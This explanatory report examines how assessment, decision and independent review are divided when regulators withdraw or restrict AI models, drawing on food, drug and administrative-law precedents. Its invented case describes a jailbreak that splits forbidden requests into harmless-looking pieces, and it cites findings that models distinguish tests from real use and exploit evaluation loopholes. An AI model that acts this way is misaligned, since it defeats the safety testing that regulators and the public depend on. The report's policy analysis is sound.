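# Who assesses, who decides and who reviews when a regulator withdraws or restricts an AI system

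## What are assessment, decision and review, and what does withdrawing an AI model involve?

Taking an artificial intelligence (AI) system off the market, or limiting who may use it, involves three kinds of work. Assessment is finding out what the system can do, how likely it is to cause harm and how good its safeguards are. Decision is the binding choice to withdraw the system, restrict it or leave it alone, and it includes a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Independent review is an examination of that choice by someone who did not make it and does not answer to whoever did.

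Most of the systems in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Who should assess, decide and review has become a practical question. On 12 June 2026, the developer Anthropic received a US government order and, under it, cut off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

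### One report, three jobs

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a model with filters meant to stop it from helping anyone break into computer networks. A university researcher writes to the government that the filters fail if a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

Engineers at a government testing office try the trick on 200 requests, and it works on 60. Then they check whether the attack code in the answers runs, whether someone with little training could use it, and whether other models on the market give the same help without any trick. They also measure how long the company's monitoring takes to detect them. All of this is assessment, and deciding what to do about the findings is a separate step.

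In the decision step, a deputy minister reads the findings and orders the company to serve the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Another deputy minister could accept every number in the test report and still leave the model alone, because hospitals rely on it or because she is willing to tolerate more risk. Specialists in risk management also separate assessment from decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in distinguishing risk analysis, which works out likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the risk is acceptable. In *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, the AI ethicist Alessio Tartaro also treats assessment and decision as separate steps, and in his scheme the decision must account for things that a risk assessment leaves out, such as the damage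 the recall itself would do.

Assessment and decision are not completely separate, because someone who chooses to test for attack code rather than fraud has already judged what matters. Ziosi and colleagues place that choice in a planning stage, before testing starts.

The company objects, arguing that the trick is narrow and that it has since closed most of the gap. A tribunal outside the ministry hears the objection, which makes this an independent review. If the deputy minister had reread the file herself or given it to her assistant, the company would have got a reconsideration, but not an independent one.

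### How far apart the jobs can stand

The weakest form of separation divides the work within one office. An engineer tests the model, the head of the office decides whether to withdraw or restrict it, and a colleague reviews the file when the company complains. This is quick, and everyone involved understands the technical detail. But the review does not count as independent, because the colleague reports to the head of the office.

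An agency can go further by giving the reviewing unit its own chief and forbidding its staff to discuss the case with the people who prepared it. The units still share a budget and an agency head. With separate agencies, the engineers might work for a scientific institute and the deputy minister for a ministry. Neither can then quietly rewrite the other's work, although one president or cabinet may be able to replace the heads of both. A court is the most independent reviewer, since a government cannot ordinarily dismiss a judge for striking down its order, but it also has the fewest people who can read a test log.

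The distance between tester and decider need not match the distance between decider and reviewer. A country could keep testing and deciding in one office and send only the review to a court, or it could separate the testers from the decider and offer very little review. *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), a guide by the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government, gives an example of testers separated from the decider. A committee of experts recommended which drugs should be available as pharmaceutical benefits, and a minister decided. The Council saw no point in letting anyone appeal against the recommendation alone, because the minister was free to ignore it. But where a decision is open to review, the Council thought that any outside expert's opinion behind it should be open to review too. On that approach, the company in the invented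 case could not contest the test report as soon as the engineers finished it, but could do so once the deputy minister had acted.

### What a reviewer may do

In merits review, the reviewer may decide afresh whether the decision was right. The Administrative Review Council describes the reviewer as taking the first decision-maker's place, reconsidering the facts, the law and the policy, and arriving at the "correct and preferable" decision. A decision is correct if it is lawful, and preferable if it is the best of the lawful options on the facts. So a merits tribunal could hear the engineers and the company's own experts, conclude that a cap on requests per hour would be enough, and replace the deputy minister's order with that cap.

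Judicial review is narrower. A court asks whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, usually with some deference on the facts. It checks whether a statute gave the deputy minister this power, whether she heard the company first if the law required it, and whether her reasons connect with the test results. Even a judge who thinks the order unwise must let it stand if it meets all three requirements. If it fails any of them, the ministry will often have to start again, and it may then issue the same order with better reasons.

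Peter Cane, in *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, argues that the contrast is less stark than lawyers tend to make it. The invented case gives his argument some support. A judge has to read the tests to see whether the reasons follow from them, and the more closely the judge reads them, the nearer the judge comes to deciding the matter afresh.

Merits review is not always available. The Administrative Review Council supported it for nearly every decision that affects someone's interests, including decisions by expert bodies. But the Council accepted a rare exception for matters of the highest political consequence, such as national security, usually where a minister makes the decision personally. An order against an AI model might or might not fall within that exception.

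An order may apply while it is under review, unless it is suspended by a ruling called a stay. If the tribunal takes eight weeks and there is no stay, the company loses eight weeks of business even if it wins. A stay would prevent that loss, but it would also give anyone who has learned the researcher's trick eight weeks to use it. The ruling on the stay therefore determines who bears the risk of a mistake before the tribunal has decided whether the order was right.

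The burden of proof is the duty to show that a system is dangerous, or that it is safe, and whoever has this duty loses if the evidence falls short. Suppose the engineers agree that the attack code runs but disagree about whether an amateur could do real damage with it. The model then stays on sale if the ministry has the burden, but is withdrawn if the company has it. The rule is likely to matter a good deal for frontier models, because proof is hard to obtain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

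### Withdrawal, recall, suspension and restriction

Withdrawal means ending the supply of a system, temporarily or permanently. A suspension is a withdrawal that allows the system to return, for example on a fixed date or once the company repairs its filters. A recall applies to systems customers already have. A restriction limits a system's users, uses, functions or channels of access while leaving it otherwise available.

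Withdrawal can have a narrower meaning in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition, which covers measures to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers measures to get a system back from the organisations that deploy it, take it out of service or disable it. Under these definitions, switching off a model for customers who already use it looks more like a recall, though most people would call it a withdrawal.

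There are many options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible measures into five groups. The paper is written for developers who discover a danger after release, but a regulator could order the same measures.

| Measure | What it could mean in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Only customers with a checked identity keep access |
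| Limits on frequency | A cap on requests per hour slows down anyone who splits a task into pieces |
| Limits on capabilities or features | A further filter blocks output that looks like attack code |
| Limits on uses | The company forbids use in critical infrastructure and bans customers who ignore this |
| Shutdown | The company takes the model off the market, or deletes it |

A narrow restriction works only if the developer has prepared for it. If the company has never checked who its customers are, an order to serve only checked customers shuts out everyone on the first day and is in practice a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep a list of approved users who can keep their access when others lose it.

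### Hosted models and published weights

The effect any of these orders can have depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights to itself, and customers send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. Every request passes through a point the developer controls, so the developer can end access within hours by closing it. The developer can also apply a repaired filter for all users at once.

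Publishing the weights removes that point of control. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users. But nobody can recall copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

The built-in safeguards are also weak protection. A little further training can often remove them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, so it is not hostile to open models. If a published model later turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework offers only measures around the model, such as identity checks and monitoring by the platforms that distribute it. O'Brien and colleagues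 said their own five groups of measures are largely unenforceable for open models.

The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. The largest models need so much hardware that few people can run or retrain them, although one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened hosted access, and published the weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. An order to stop would have worked until the weights were published. After that, a reviewer who found that the regulator had been wrong to allow publication would have no useful remedy to give.

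### Who bears the loss

When a hosted model goes offline, the developer loses revenue and reputation, and perhaps also customers to less careful competitors. Its own customers lose whatever they had built on the model, though they are usually not involved in the dispute between developer and regulator. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports, for example, that a medical AI group at Ashoka University in India had to drop its planned evaluation of Fable 5 after the June 2026 cut-off. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some industries, so they want fallback systems in place beforehand. The public also loses if the model was helping to protect people. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders made this complaint about the same order.

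With open-weight models, the losses from an order fall on different people. An order issued after publication may do the developer fairly little harm, and people who have downloaded the model can keep using it. The public remains exposed to the danger, including people who never used the model. Tse and colleagues write that open release shifts the burden of managing risk to users and communities, and they leave open the question of who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm. An order issued before publication hurts researchers who need the weights to study the model, small firms that cannot afford to train their own, and speakers of languages that the large developers neglect.

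### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by restricting a safe model or by leaving a dangerous one available. "Safe" here can only mean that the decision-maker would tolerate the risk if they knew all the facts. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem for policymakers in general the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

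A made-up example shows how each of the three jobs affects both errors. Suppose 100 reports of broken safeguards come in, and 10 concern models that are dangerous. The testing office flags 8 of those 10 reports, and also 9 of the 90 reports about safe models.

| What happens | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models left available |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker acts on every alarm | 9 | 2 |
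| The decision-maker acts only on the strongest test results | 2 | 5 |
| The office improves its tests, and the decision-maker acts on every alarm | 4 | 1 |
| The office keeps its old tests, the decision-maker acts on every alarm, and a tribunal then lifts 6 mistaken orders and 1 justified order | 3 | 3 |

Making the threshold for acting stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better assessment is the only change in the table that reduces both. Review removes most of the needless restrictions, but it also lifts the restriction on one dangerous model and does nothing about the two dangerous models that the tests missed. Developers appeal against orders, but people much more rarely appeal against a regulator's choice to do nothing.

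The counts also leave out how long each error lasts. A regulator that has wrongly left a hosted model available can correct the error on the day it finds out. A needless restriction can also be lifted, though the customers may not come back. No one can recall dangerous weights after they are published, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for calling a capability dangerous should be lower when the developer plans to release the model's weights.

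## Should the experts who measure a danger also decide what to do about it?

In the invented case, engineers tested the model and a deputy minister chose which order to issue. US health and environmental agencies of the 1970s usually did both jobs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for instance, estimated how much cancer a chemical might cause and then decided whether to restrict it, and people who disliked the decision attacked the estimate. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the two tasks. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which specialists call the Red Book.

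### A distinction without a new agency

The Red Book named the two tasks risk assessment and risk management, and regulators still use those names. Risk assessment uses the available facts to define how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. For a chemical, the assessors work out whether it causes a disease, how the risk grows with the dose, how much of it people take in, and how large and how uncertain the overall risk is. Risk management is the choice among possible responses, and it combines the assessment with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. The two terms correspond closely to assessment and decision in this report.

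*Recommendations*, the closing chapter of a National Academies committee's book, says agencies should keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a danger and deciding what to do about it. It warns that an assessment loses credibility if people merely suspect that the costs of a ban influenced how scientists read the data, and that the decision can then lose legitimacy too.

But the National Academies committee advised against moving the assessors into a separate institution, which a bill in Congress had proposed. It compared agencies that separated the two staffs to different degrees and found no clear evidence that more separation reduced the influence. It also expected separation to do some harm. Assessors need to know which limits a regulator is considering before they can calculate how much exposure would remain, and the regulator needs to hear from them how weak the evidence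 is and which assumptions the result depends on. A separate institution might also be slow to deliver its reports. And the committee thought the basic problem was a lack of knowledge about the hazards, which no reorganisation could fix.

So the committee relied on procedure, recommending that an agency write out its assessment before it decides, show which parts rest on science and which on policy, and publish the result. Scientists from outside the agency should criticise the assessment early, because agencies listen less once they have announced a plan. The agency would not have to follow their criticism, but it should answer it in public, and a poor answer might help someone challenge the decision in court. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment to the scientists promptly afterwards. The EPA endorsed the distinction between assessing a danger and deciding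 what to do about it in 1984, and later EPA guidance used it to divide the agency's staff into two groups with different responsibilities.

Twenty-six years after the Red Book, *Science and Decisions* (2009), also from the National Academies, corrected the model. Some major assessments were taking more than ten years, and the EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s. The available science also often did not match what decision-makers needed to know. Its committee therefore wanted decision-makers, assessors and affected groups to meet at the start, list the possible responses, and agree on what the assessors should find out about each. The committee still supported keeping assessment conceptually separate from management, so the assessors would answer those questions without the decision-makers' help.

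### Europe builds a separate institution

The EU went further after the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The European Commission banned exports of British beef after consulting its veterinary committees, according to a court summary on Lexploria. But in 1997 a European Parliament inquiry accused the Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health and criticised the weight of British experts in the scientific committee that had advised on BSE. People then had reason to distrust the scientific findings as well as the decisions.

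*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks but cannot ban anything. The Commission and the member states decide what to do. The regulation requires assessments to be independent, objective and transparent, and decision-makers must take the results into account but need not follow them. In the preamble, the European Union (2002) accepted that science alone sometimes cannot supply everything a decision needs, and that economic, ethical and other considerations may legitimately count. If EFSA found that an additive slightly raised the risk of a disease, the Commission and the member states could still choose between a ban, a maximum dose and a warning label. The regulation also requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to cooperate so that assessment and management fit together.

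The American committee had rejected a separate agency of this kind, and the two choices may reflect different problems. The Americans thought they mainly lacked data, which a new agency would not supply. The Europeans had to restore trust in findings from an institution with a market to protect, and a separate agency can help with that even if its scientists are no better than the old ones.

### Overruling the scientists

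If experts only advise, a decision-maker can reject their advice. The leading EU case on how to do so properly is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Some governments feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee for animal nutrition concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, still banned virginiamycin across the EU that December. According to the German Law Journal's case note *Precautionary Principle*, another group of experts was already preparing a report on antibiotic resistance for mid-1999, but the Council did not wait for it.

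Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban. The court held that a scientific opinion does not bind the institution that receives it, because experts have scientific authority but voters did not choose them and cannot hold them responsible. An institution that disregards the opinion must explain why, responding to it point by point with reasons of at least the same scientific standard. It could rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of equal weight.

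The Council met the court's test because it had accepted parts of the committee's analysis and had reports from other international, EU and national bodies that took the danger more seriously. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims in September 2002 (UNEP 2002). The ban stayed in force during the case because the court's president had refused to suspend it, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 48/99*, 1999).

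The judgment leaves politicians a good deal of freedom, because a court that looks only for obvious errors will seldom reject a reasoned choice between two respectable bodies of evidence. But under the rule, a minister who dislikes a finding cannot override it without saying what is wrong with it. In a parallel case about another antibiotic, *Alpharma v Council*, the same court said that institutions may act without consulting the scientific committees only in exceptional circumstances, and only if something else guarantees scientific objectivity.

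### How the EU suspends a medicine

EU medicines law builds the same duty into its procedures. Suppose that the trials behind a medicine turn out to be unreliable. Under EUR-Lex's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the ordinary route to a suspension then runs as follows:

1. A member state or the Commission refers the matter to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a committee of experts from the national authorities examines it. One member, the rapporteur, leads the work. The committee normally has 60 days to give a reasoned opinion.
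2. The company may ask for a re-examination. It has 15 days to say so and 60 days from the opinion to give its grounds. The committee then appoints a different rapporteur and has another 60 days.
3. The Commission drafts a decision within 15 days of receiving the final opinion. If the draft differs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation.
4. The member states comment, normally within 22 days. If they raise an important new scientific question, the file goes back to the EMA.
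5. The Commission adopts the decision, which the company can challenge in the EU courts.

If everyone uses the full time, this takes about eight months. Regulation 726/2004, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2022), limits the re-examination to the points the company has raised and the data the committee had when it gave its first opinion. A company could show that the committee had misread a trial, but it could not submit a new trial. Although the rapporteur changes, the same committee votes again. The re-examination is serious, but independent review begins only when the company goes to court.

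A faster procedure applies when a member state or the Commission is considering a suspension because of data on side effects. *Directive 2001/83/EC* gives a specialist safety committee 60 days to make a recommendation, and then gives the EMA's main medicines committee 30 days to adopt an opinion. Either committee can agree to a shorter deadline. If the main committee disagrees with the safety committee, it must explain the scientific grounds. The procedure has no re-examination step. If urgent action is needed, a member state can suspend the medicine on its own territory immediately, but it must tell the others why by the next working day. The Commission can also take temporary measures at any stage.

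In both procedures the experts weigh the medicine's benefits against its risks and recommend a specific measure, such as suspension or a new warning. The Commission makes the binding decision, but it has to explain that decision in detail only if it disagrees with the experts, which gives it a reason to agree. So EU medicines law formally separates the decision from the assessment, but lets the assessors influence the decision much more than EFSA's role would suggest.

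The EU has adopted replacements for these rules, publishing a new regulation and a new directive on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. The existing rules apply until then, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains. The reform keeps both of the committees described above and cuts the time for assessing new medicines from 210 to 180 days.

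### Value choices inside the findings

The case for separating assessment from decision-making assumes that people can tell scientific findings from value judgments, which is often difficult. Belzer (2012) argues in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* that officials cannot be sure a regulation does what they intend unless they can make this distinction.

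Suppose a hypothetical chemical gives 10% of rats cancer at a dose of 100 units. People take in 0.1 units, and nobody can run an experiment large enough to detect the effect of so small a dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 1 person in 10,000 will get cancer, or 1,000 people in a population of 10 million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, there may be no cases. The rat experiment can't show which is true, so an assessor has to assume one, and that assumption will probably determine whether the chemical stays on the market.

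Regulators call such a standard assumption a default. The Red Book committee knew that defaults mix science with policy, so it wanted agencies to set them in advance and in writing. D. Warner North, a member of the committee, later argued in a National Academies volume that without a general rule, the choice falls to individual assessors, or to managers who already know whether they want to regulate. If an agency sets a rule, it chooses the default before it knows which company will suffer, and departs from it only for scientific reasons.

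Some defaults go unnoticed, however. *Science and Decisions* gives the example of chemicals that nobody has studied properly. Assessments often leave them out, so decisions treat them as if they had been found safe. Having a separate institution do the assessment doesn't expose this kind of assumption and may even hide it, because people are more likely to take an independent agency's report as pure science.

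The other objection is that assessors who never decide may answer the wrong question. A chemist can spend years estimating exactly how dangerous a solvent is when the regulator only wants to know whether better ventilation would remove most of the danger. Early planning, as the 2009 committee recommended, meets much of this objection. But it also lets officials steer the work towards questions with convenient answers, so someone should record what they asked for.

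On balance, these objections weaken the case for separate institutions more than they weaken the distinction between assessment and decision. If a written assessment states its default assumptions, outsiders can see who chose what, wherever the assessors work. Separate institutions help most when the decision-maker has a stake in the finding, as the Commission did with beef.

### "Materially helps an attacker"

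AI assessments have the same difficulty. Suppose the engineers in the invented case report that the model "materially helps an attacker". It sounds like a measurement, so the deputy minister may think that only the response is left for her to choose. But suppose the finding rests on an experiment in which three groups of 100 amateurs tried to break into a practice network:

| What the group could use | Amateurs who got in |
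|---|---|
| A search engine | 10 |
| Another model already on sale | 22 |
| The model under investigation | 25 |

If "materially" means at least doubling an attacker's chances, the model meets that threshold when compared with a search engine but not when compared with the other model. Both comparisons are reasonable, since the first shows what AI adds to the danger and the second shows what withdrawing this one model would achieve. But under the second, each new model can look harmless beside the last one while the danger from all of them grows. The engineers also chose to test amateurs, and a skilled attacker might gain nothing or a great deal.

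The engineers' numbers also depend on a default assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests from real use. If so, the engineers must either take the 25 at face value or assume that the true figure is higher, and they have no more direct evidence for that choice than the toxicologist has for the smallest doses.

Under the Red Book's approach, the government would set a public rule before any particular model was under suspicion. The rule would settle the comparison, the meaning of "materially" and the allowance for hidden abilities. The engineers would report the three numbers and apply the rule. The rule would need frequent revision, because the models on sale change within months. The same applies to bodies that assess without deciding, such as the EU's scientific panel on AI, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's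 office for testing AI models.

The 2009 correction would change the experiment. The deputy minister cannot tell from the finding of material help alone which measure would work. If the engineers repeat the test once with a cap on requests and once with a new filter, and 21 amateurs get in with the cap and 12 with the filter, she has a reason to prefer the filter, but she still has to judge whether 12 is tolerable.

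If she accepts the engineers' numbers but still leaves the model alone, she owes the public an explanation of her priorities. If they find that the model gives attackers no material help and she withdraws it because she believes it is dangerous, she is disputing their finding. Under the *Pfizer* rule, she would then need evidence of comparable quality, such as a second laboratory's tests or records of real attacks, and would have to explain why it outweighs theirs.

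## Why should someone other than the decision-maker review the decision?

Under the *Pfizer* rule, the deputy minister in the invented case would need reasons of scientific quality to overrule her engineers. That requirement would help the company very little if she also judged whether she had met it.

An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be the judge in their own cause. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) names two situations in which the risk of bias is too high. In one, the judge stands to gain or lose money from the outcome, and in the other, one side has personally abused or criticised the judge. Probably neither applies to the deputy minister, but she signed an order that shut out paying customers, and lifting it would mean admitting that they lost their service for nothing. She may also rely on things the engineers told her in conversation, which the company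 has never had a chance to answer. *In re Murchison* (1955) involved a state judge who questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt, and then tried and convicted them himself. The Supreme Court objected partly because he had very likely drawn on his own impressions of the secret session, which nobody could cross-examine him about.

The main argument for independent review is that a new reviewer, even one no cleverer than the deputy minister, is less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. This argument doesn't settle how separate the reviewer must be from the original decision-maker, and US and European law differ on that.

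### Separation inside an American agency

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the main US statute on how federal agencies act, lets one agency both investigate and decide a case, but separates the staff who do the two jobs. The central rule is section 554(d) of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*. Suppose an agency licensed AI models and wanted to revoke a licence. The engineer who investigated could testify at the hearing, and the lawyer who brought the case could argue it there, but neither could advise or supervise the official who runs the hearing and writes the first decision. That official also could not discuss a disputed fact with anyone unless all parties had notice and a chance to take part.

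Section 554(d) has an exception for applications for initial licences. The U.S. Department of Justice (1947) explained in a manual on the new Act that granting a first licence is much like making a rule, because it depends on policy and nobody is accused of anything. Revocations and suspensions remain subject to section 554(d) because they usually involve an accusation about past conduct. However, if a researcher finds a new way round an AI model's filters, the agency may want to withdraw the model without blaming the developer. Its reasoning would be much like that for a first licence, but the Act would still treat the withdrawal as a revocation.

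The exception for agency heads weakens the rule far more, because a commissioner who has directed an investigation may still vote on the outcome. According to the manual, Congress accepted this because the head of an agency is inherently responsible for both the prosecution and the decision. So if the deputy minister ran a US agency, the Act would let her make the final decision even though it would keep her engineers out of it.

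Section 554 also applies only where another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing, so it would not cover withdrawals of AI models under a law that did not require one. It excludes military and foreign affairs functions, as well as decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. The U.S. Department of Justice gave grain grading as an example of a decision based on tests. A formal hearing would add delay but no protection, because the skilled inspector who examined the grain would settle the matter anyway. That reasoning suits grain better than AI models, because two laboratories can run the same attack tests and still disagree about whether 25 successes out of 100 amount to material help.

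Another part of the Act, section 558(c) of the U.S. Code, protects licence holders before a case begins. An agency that wants to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence must first tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify doing so, then give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. In the invented case, the agency would send the company a letter describing the split-request trick, and the company could then show that the trick no longer works or repair the filter. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency that believed attackers were already using the trick would probably rely on the safety exception and act before giving notice.

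The Act defines a licence as any kind of agency approval or permission. But a developer that released its model without seeking approval has no licence, so section 558(c) would not protect it.

### Dr Larkin and the medical board

In the early 1970s Wisconsin's medical examining board, which consisted of practising physicians, could both investigate doctors and suspend their licences for up to three months, renewable once. In 1973 it investigated whether Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and split fees. It heard witnesses over two days in a session closed to the public, where Larkin's lawyer could listen but not cross-examine. It then scheduled a full hearing for 4 October to decide whether to suspend his licence.

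A federal court stopped that hearing three days before it was due, so the board never suspended Larkin. Instead it found probable cause to believe he had broken the law and asked the district attorney to start proceedings to revoke his licence. The federal court held that a board could not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation.

In April 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest, so Larkin had to show more than that the same people had investigated him and would now decide his case. The Court noted that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. Someone who finds probable cause has usually heard only one side, and can acquit after hearing both without admitting a mistake. The Court had already accepted a more extreme case in *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948). Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which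 enforces competition and consumer law, had come to believe that a pricing system was illegal before they heard from the companies that used it. The Court allowed them to decide the case because the companies could still present evidence and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing.

The Court left room for exceptions where the facts of a case make the risk of unfairness intolerable. It also said in a footnote that when the law requires a review of an earlier decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must carry it out. The footnote did not affect the Wisconsin board, which had no decision of its own to review. Under *Withrow*, the deputy minister could therefore investigate the model and then decide on an order, but she could not rely on the case to justify hearing the company's appeal as well.

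CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that a later ruling, *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), casts doubt on part of *Withrow*. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have taken part in a death-penalty appeal because he had approved the request for a death sentence years earlier as a prosecutor. An agency head who approves charges and later votes on them is in a similar position. But the Court did not discuss agencies in *Williams*, so *Withrow* still applies to them.

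Separation may also be less of a burden than the board's lawyers feared. While the case was under way, the Wisconsin board began assigning each investigation to a single member and keeping the others out of it. In Minnesota licensing cases, according to Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 3.7* (2015), one state lawyer commonly represents the agency's staff while another advises the board or commissioner who decides.

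### US agencies after *Slaughter*

Since 2024, three Supreme Court rulings have changed who can check a US agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accuses of fraud have a right to a jury if the agency seeks fines, so the SEC could no longer use its own judges for those cases. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* groups the third ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, with these two as decisions that constrain regulators.

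Suppose a statute let an agency withdraw "unsafe software". After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide, without deferring to the agency, whether that term covers a model whose filters sometimes fail. The court would still normally defer to the agency's findings about how often they fail, because the ruling did not change deference on facts. *Jarkesy* concerned fines, and its effect on an order that only takes a product off the market is less clear.

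In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld it. The majority held that making rules for private companies, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court are all uses of executive power, and that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power. Members of dozens of other commissions can now probably be removed at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A separate ruling that day preserved the protection of Federal Reserve governors. The Court left open what will happen to the administrative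 law judges who hear cases inside agencies.

The majority argued that the President's power to remove officials makes them accountable. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials the President can remove answer to the President, who answers to the voters. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) also quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it raised the President above branches of government that were once his equals.

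*Slaughter* makes it harder to set up an independent reviewer inside the US executive branch. Congress could create a board of engineers to hear appeals against AI orders, but if the President could fire them all, they would answer to the same person as the official whose order they were reviewing. The ruling may leave more room for independent assessors. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the majority preserved one point from the 1935 case, that the members of an agency with no executive power need not be removable at will. An office that only tests models and publishes the results might qualify, though the Court did not define the limits of executive power.

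Congress can still impose procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, so that the President's party could not act alone. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. A developer who wants a review that does not depend on the President would have to go to court, and the value of that review depends on what the court can examine.

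### When a court can cure the defect

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal" when someone determines their civil rights and obligations. Ministers and planning officers routinely make such decisions, although they are not independent tribunals. The European Court of Human Rights therefore looks at the procedure as a whole, so a decision by someone who is not independent can stand if the person affected can then go to a court with "full jurisdiction".

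The Court has accepted much less than the merits review that the phrase suggests. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), published by the online law archive BAILII, a local council ordered a landowner to demolish two buildings. He appealed to a planning inspector, whom the responsible minister could remove from the case at any time. The Court held that this power alone deprived the inspector of the appearance of independence, even though the minister rarely used it. The landowner could then appeal to the High Court, which could not hear new evidence or substitute its own view of the merits. It could annul the decision only on limited grounds, such as the inspector ignoring a relevant factor or making a finding that no evidence supported. The Court considered this review sufficient because nobody disputed the basic facts, the inspector had followed a fair procedure, and the remaining questions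 were matters of planning policy.

British judges took the idea further in *Alconbury* (2001), about a minister who decided planning cases in which his own policy was at stake. Estates Gazette's *R v Secretary of State for the Environment Transport and the Regions* reports that a lower court found this unacceptable because he was judge in his own cause. The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. Lord Hoffmann, one of its judges, argued that in a democracy elected bodies, or people accountable to them, should decide what the general interest requires, while independent courts make sure they act lawfully. His view of accountability resembles Roberts's, but he applied it to policy choices.

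The approach fails when the dispute is about a plain fact. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a woman with poor English missed the deadline for renewing her housing benefit and lost £860 because the council did not accept that she had good cause. Three councillors from the same council heard her appeal. The council also had money at stake, because the central government normally refunded 95% of the benefit but only 50% when a claimant had good cause for a late claim. The councillors found that she must have received letters about her council tax, although nobody produced one. A judge could not rehear the evidence, so no independent body ever decided whether she was telling the truth. Landmark Chambers' *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* explains that the Court ruled that judicial review could not adequately correct a finding of simple fact by people with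 that connection to the council.

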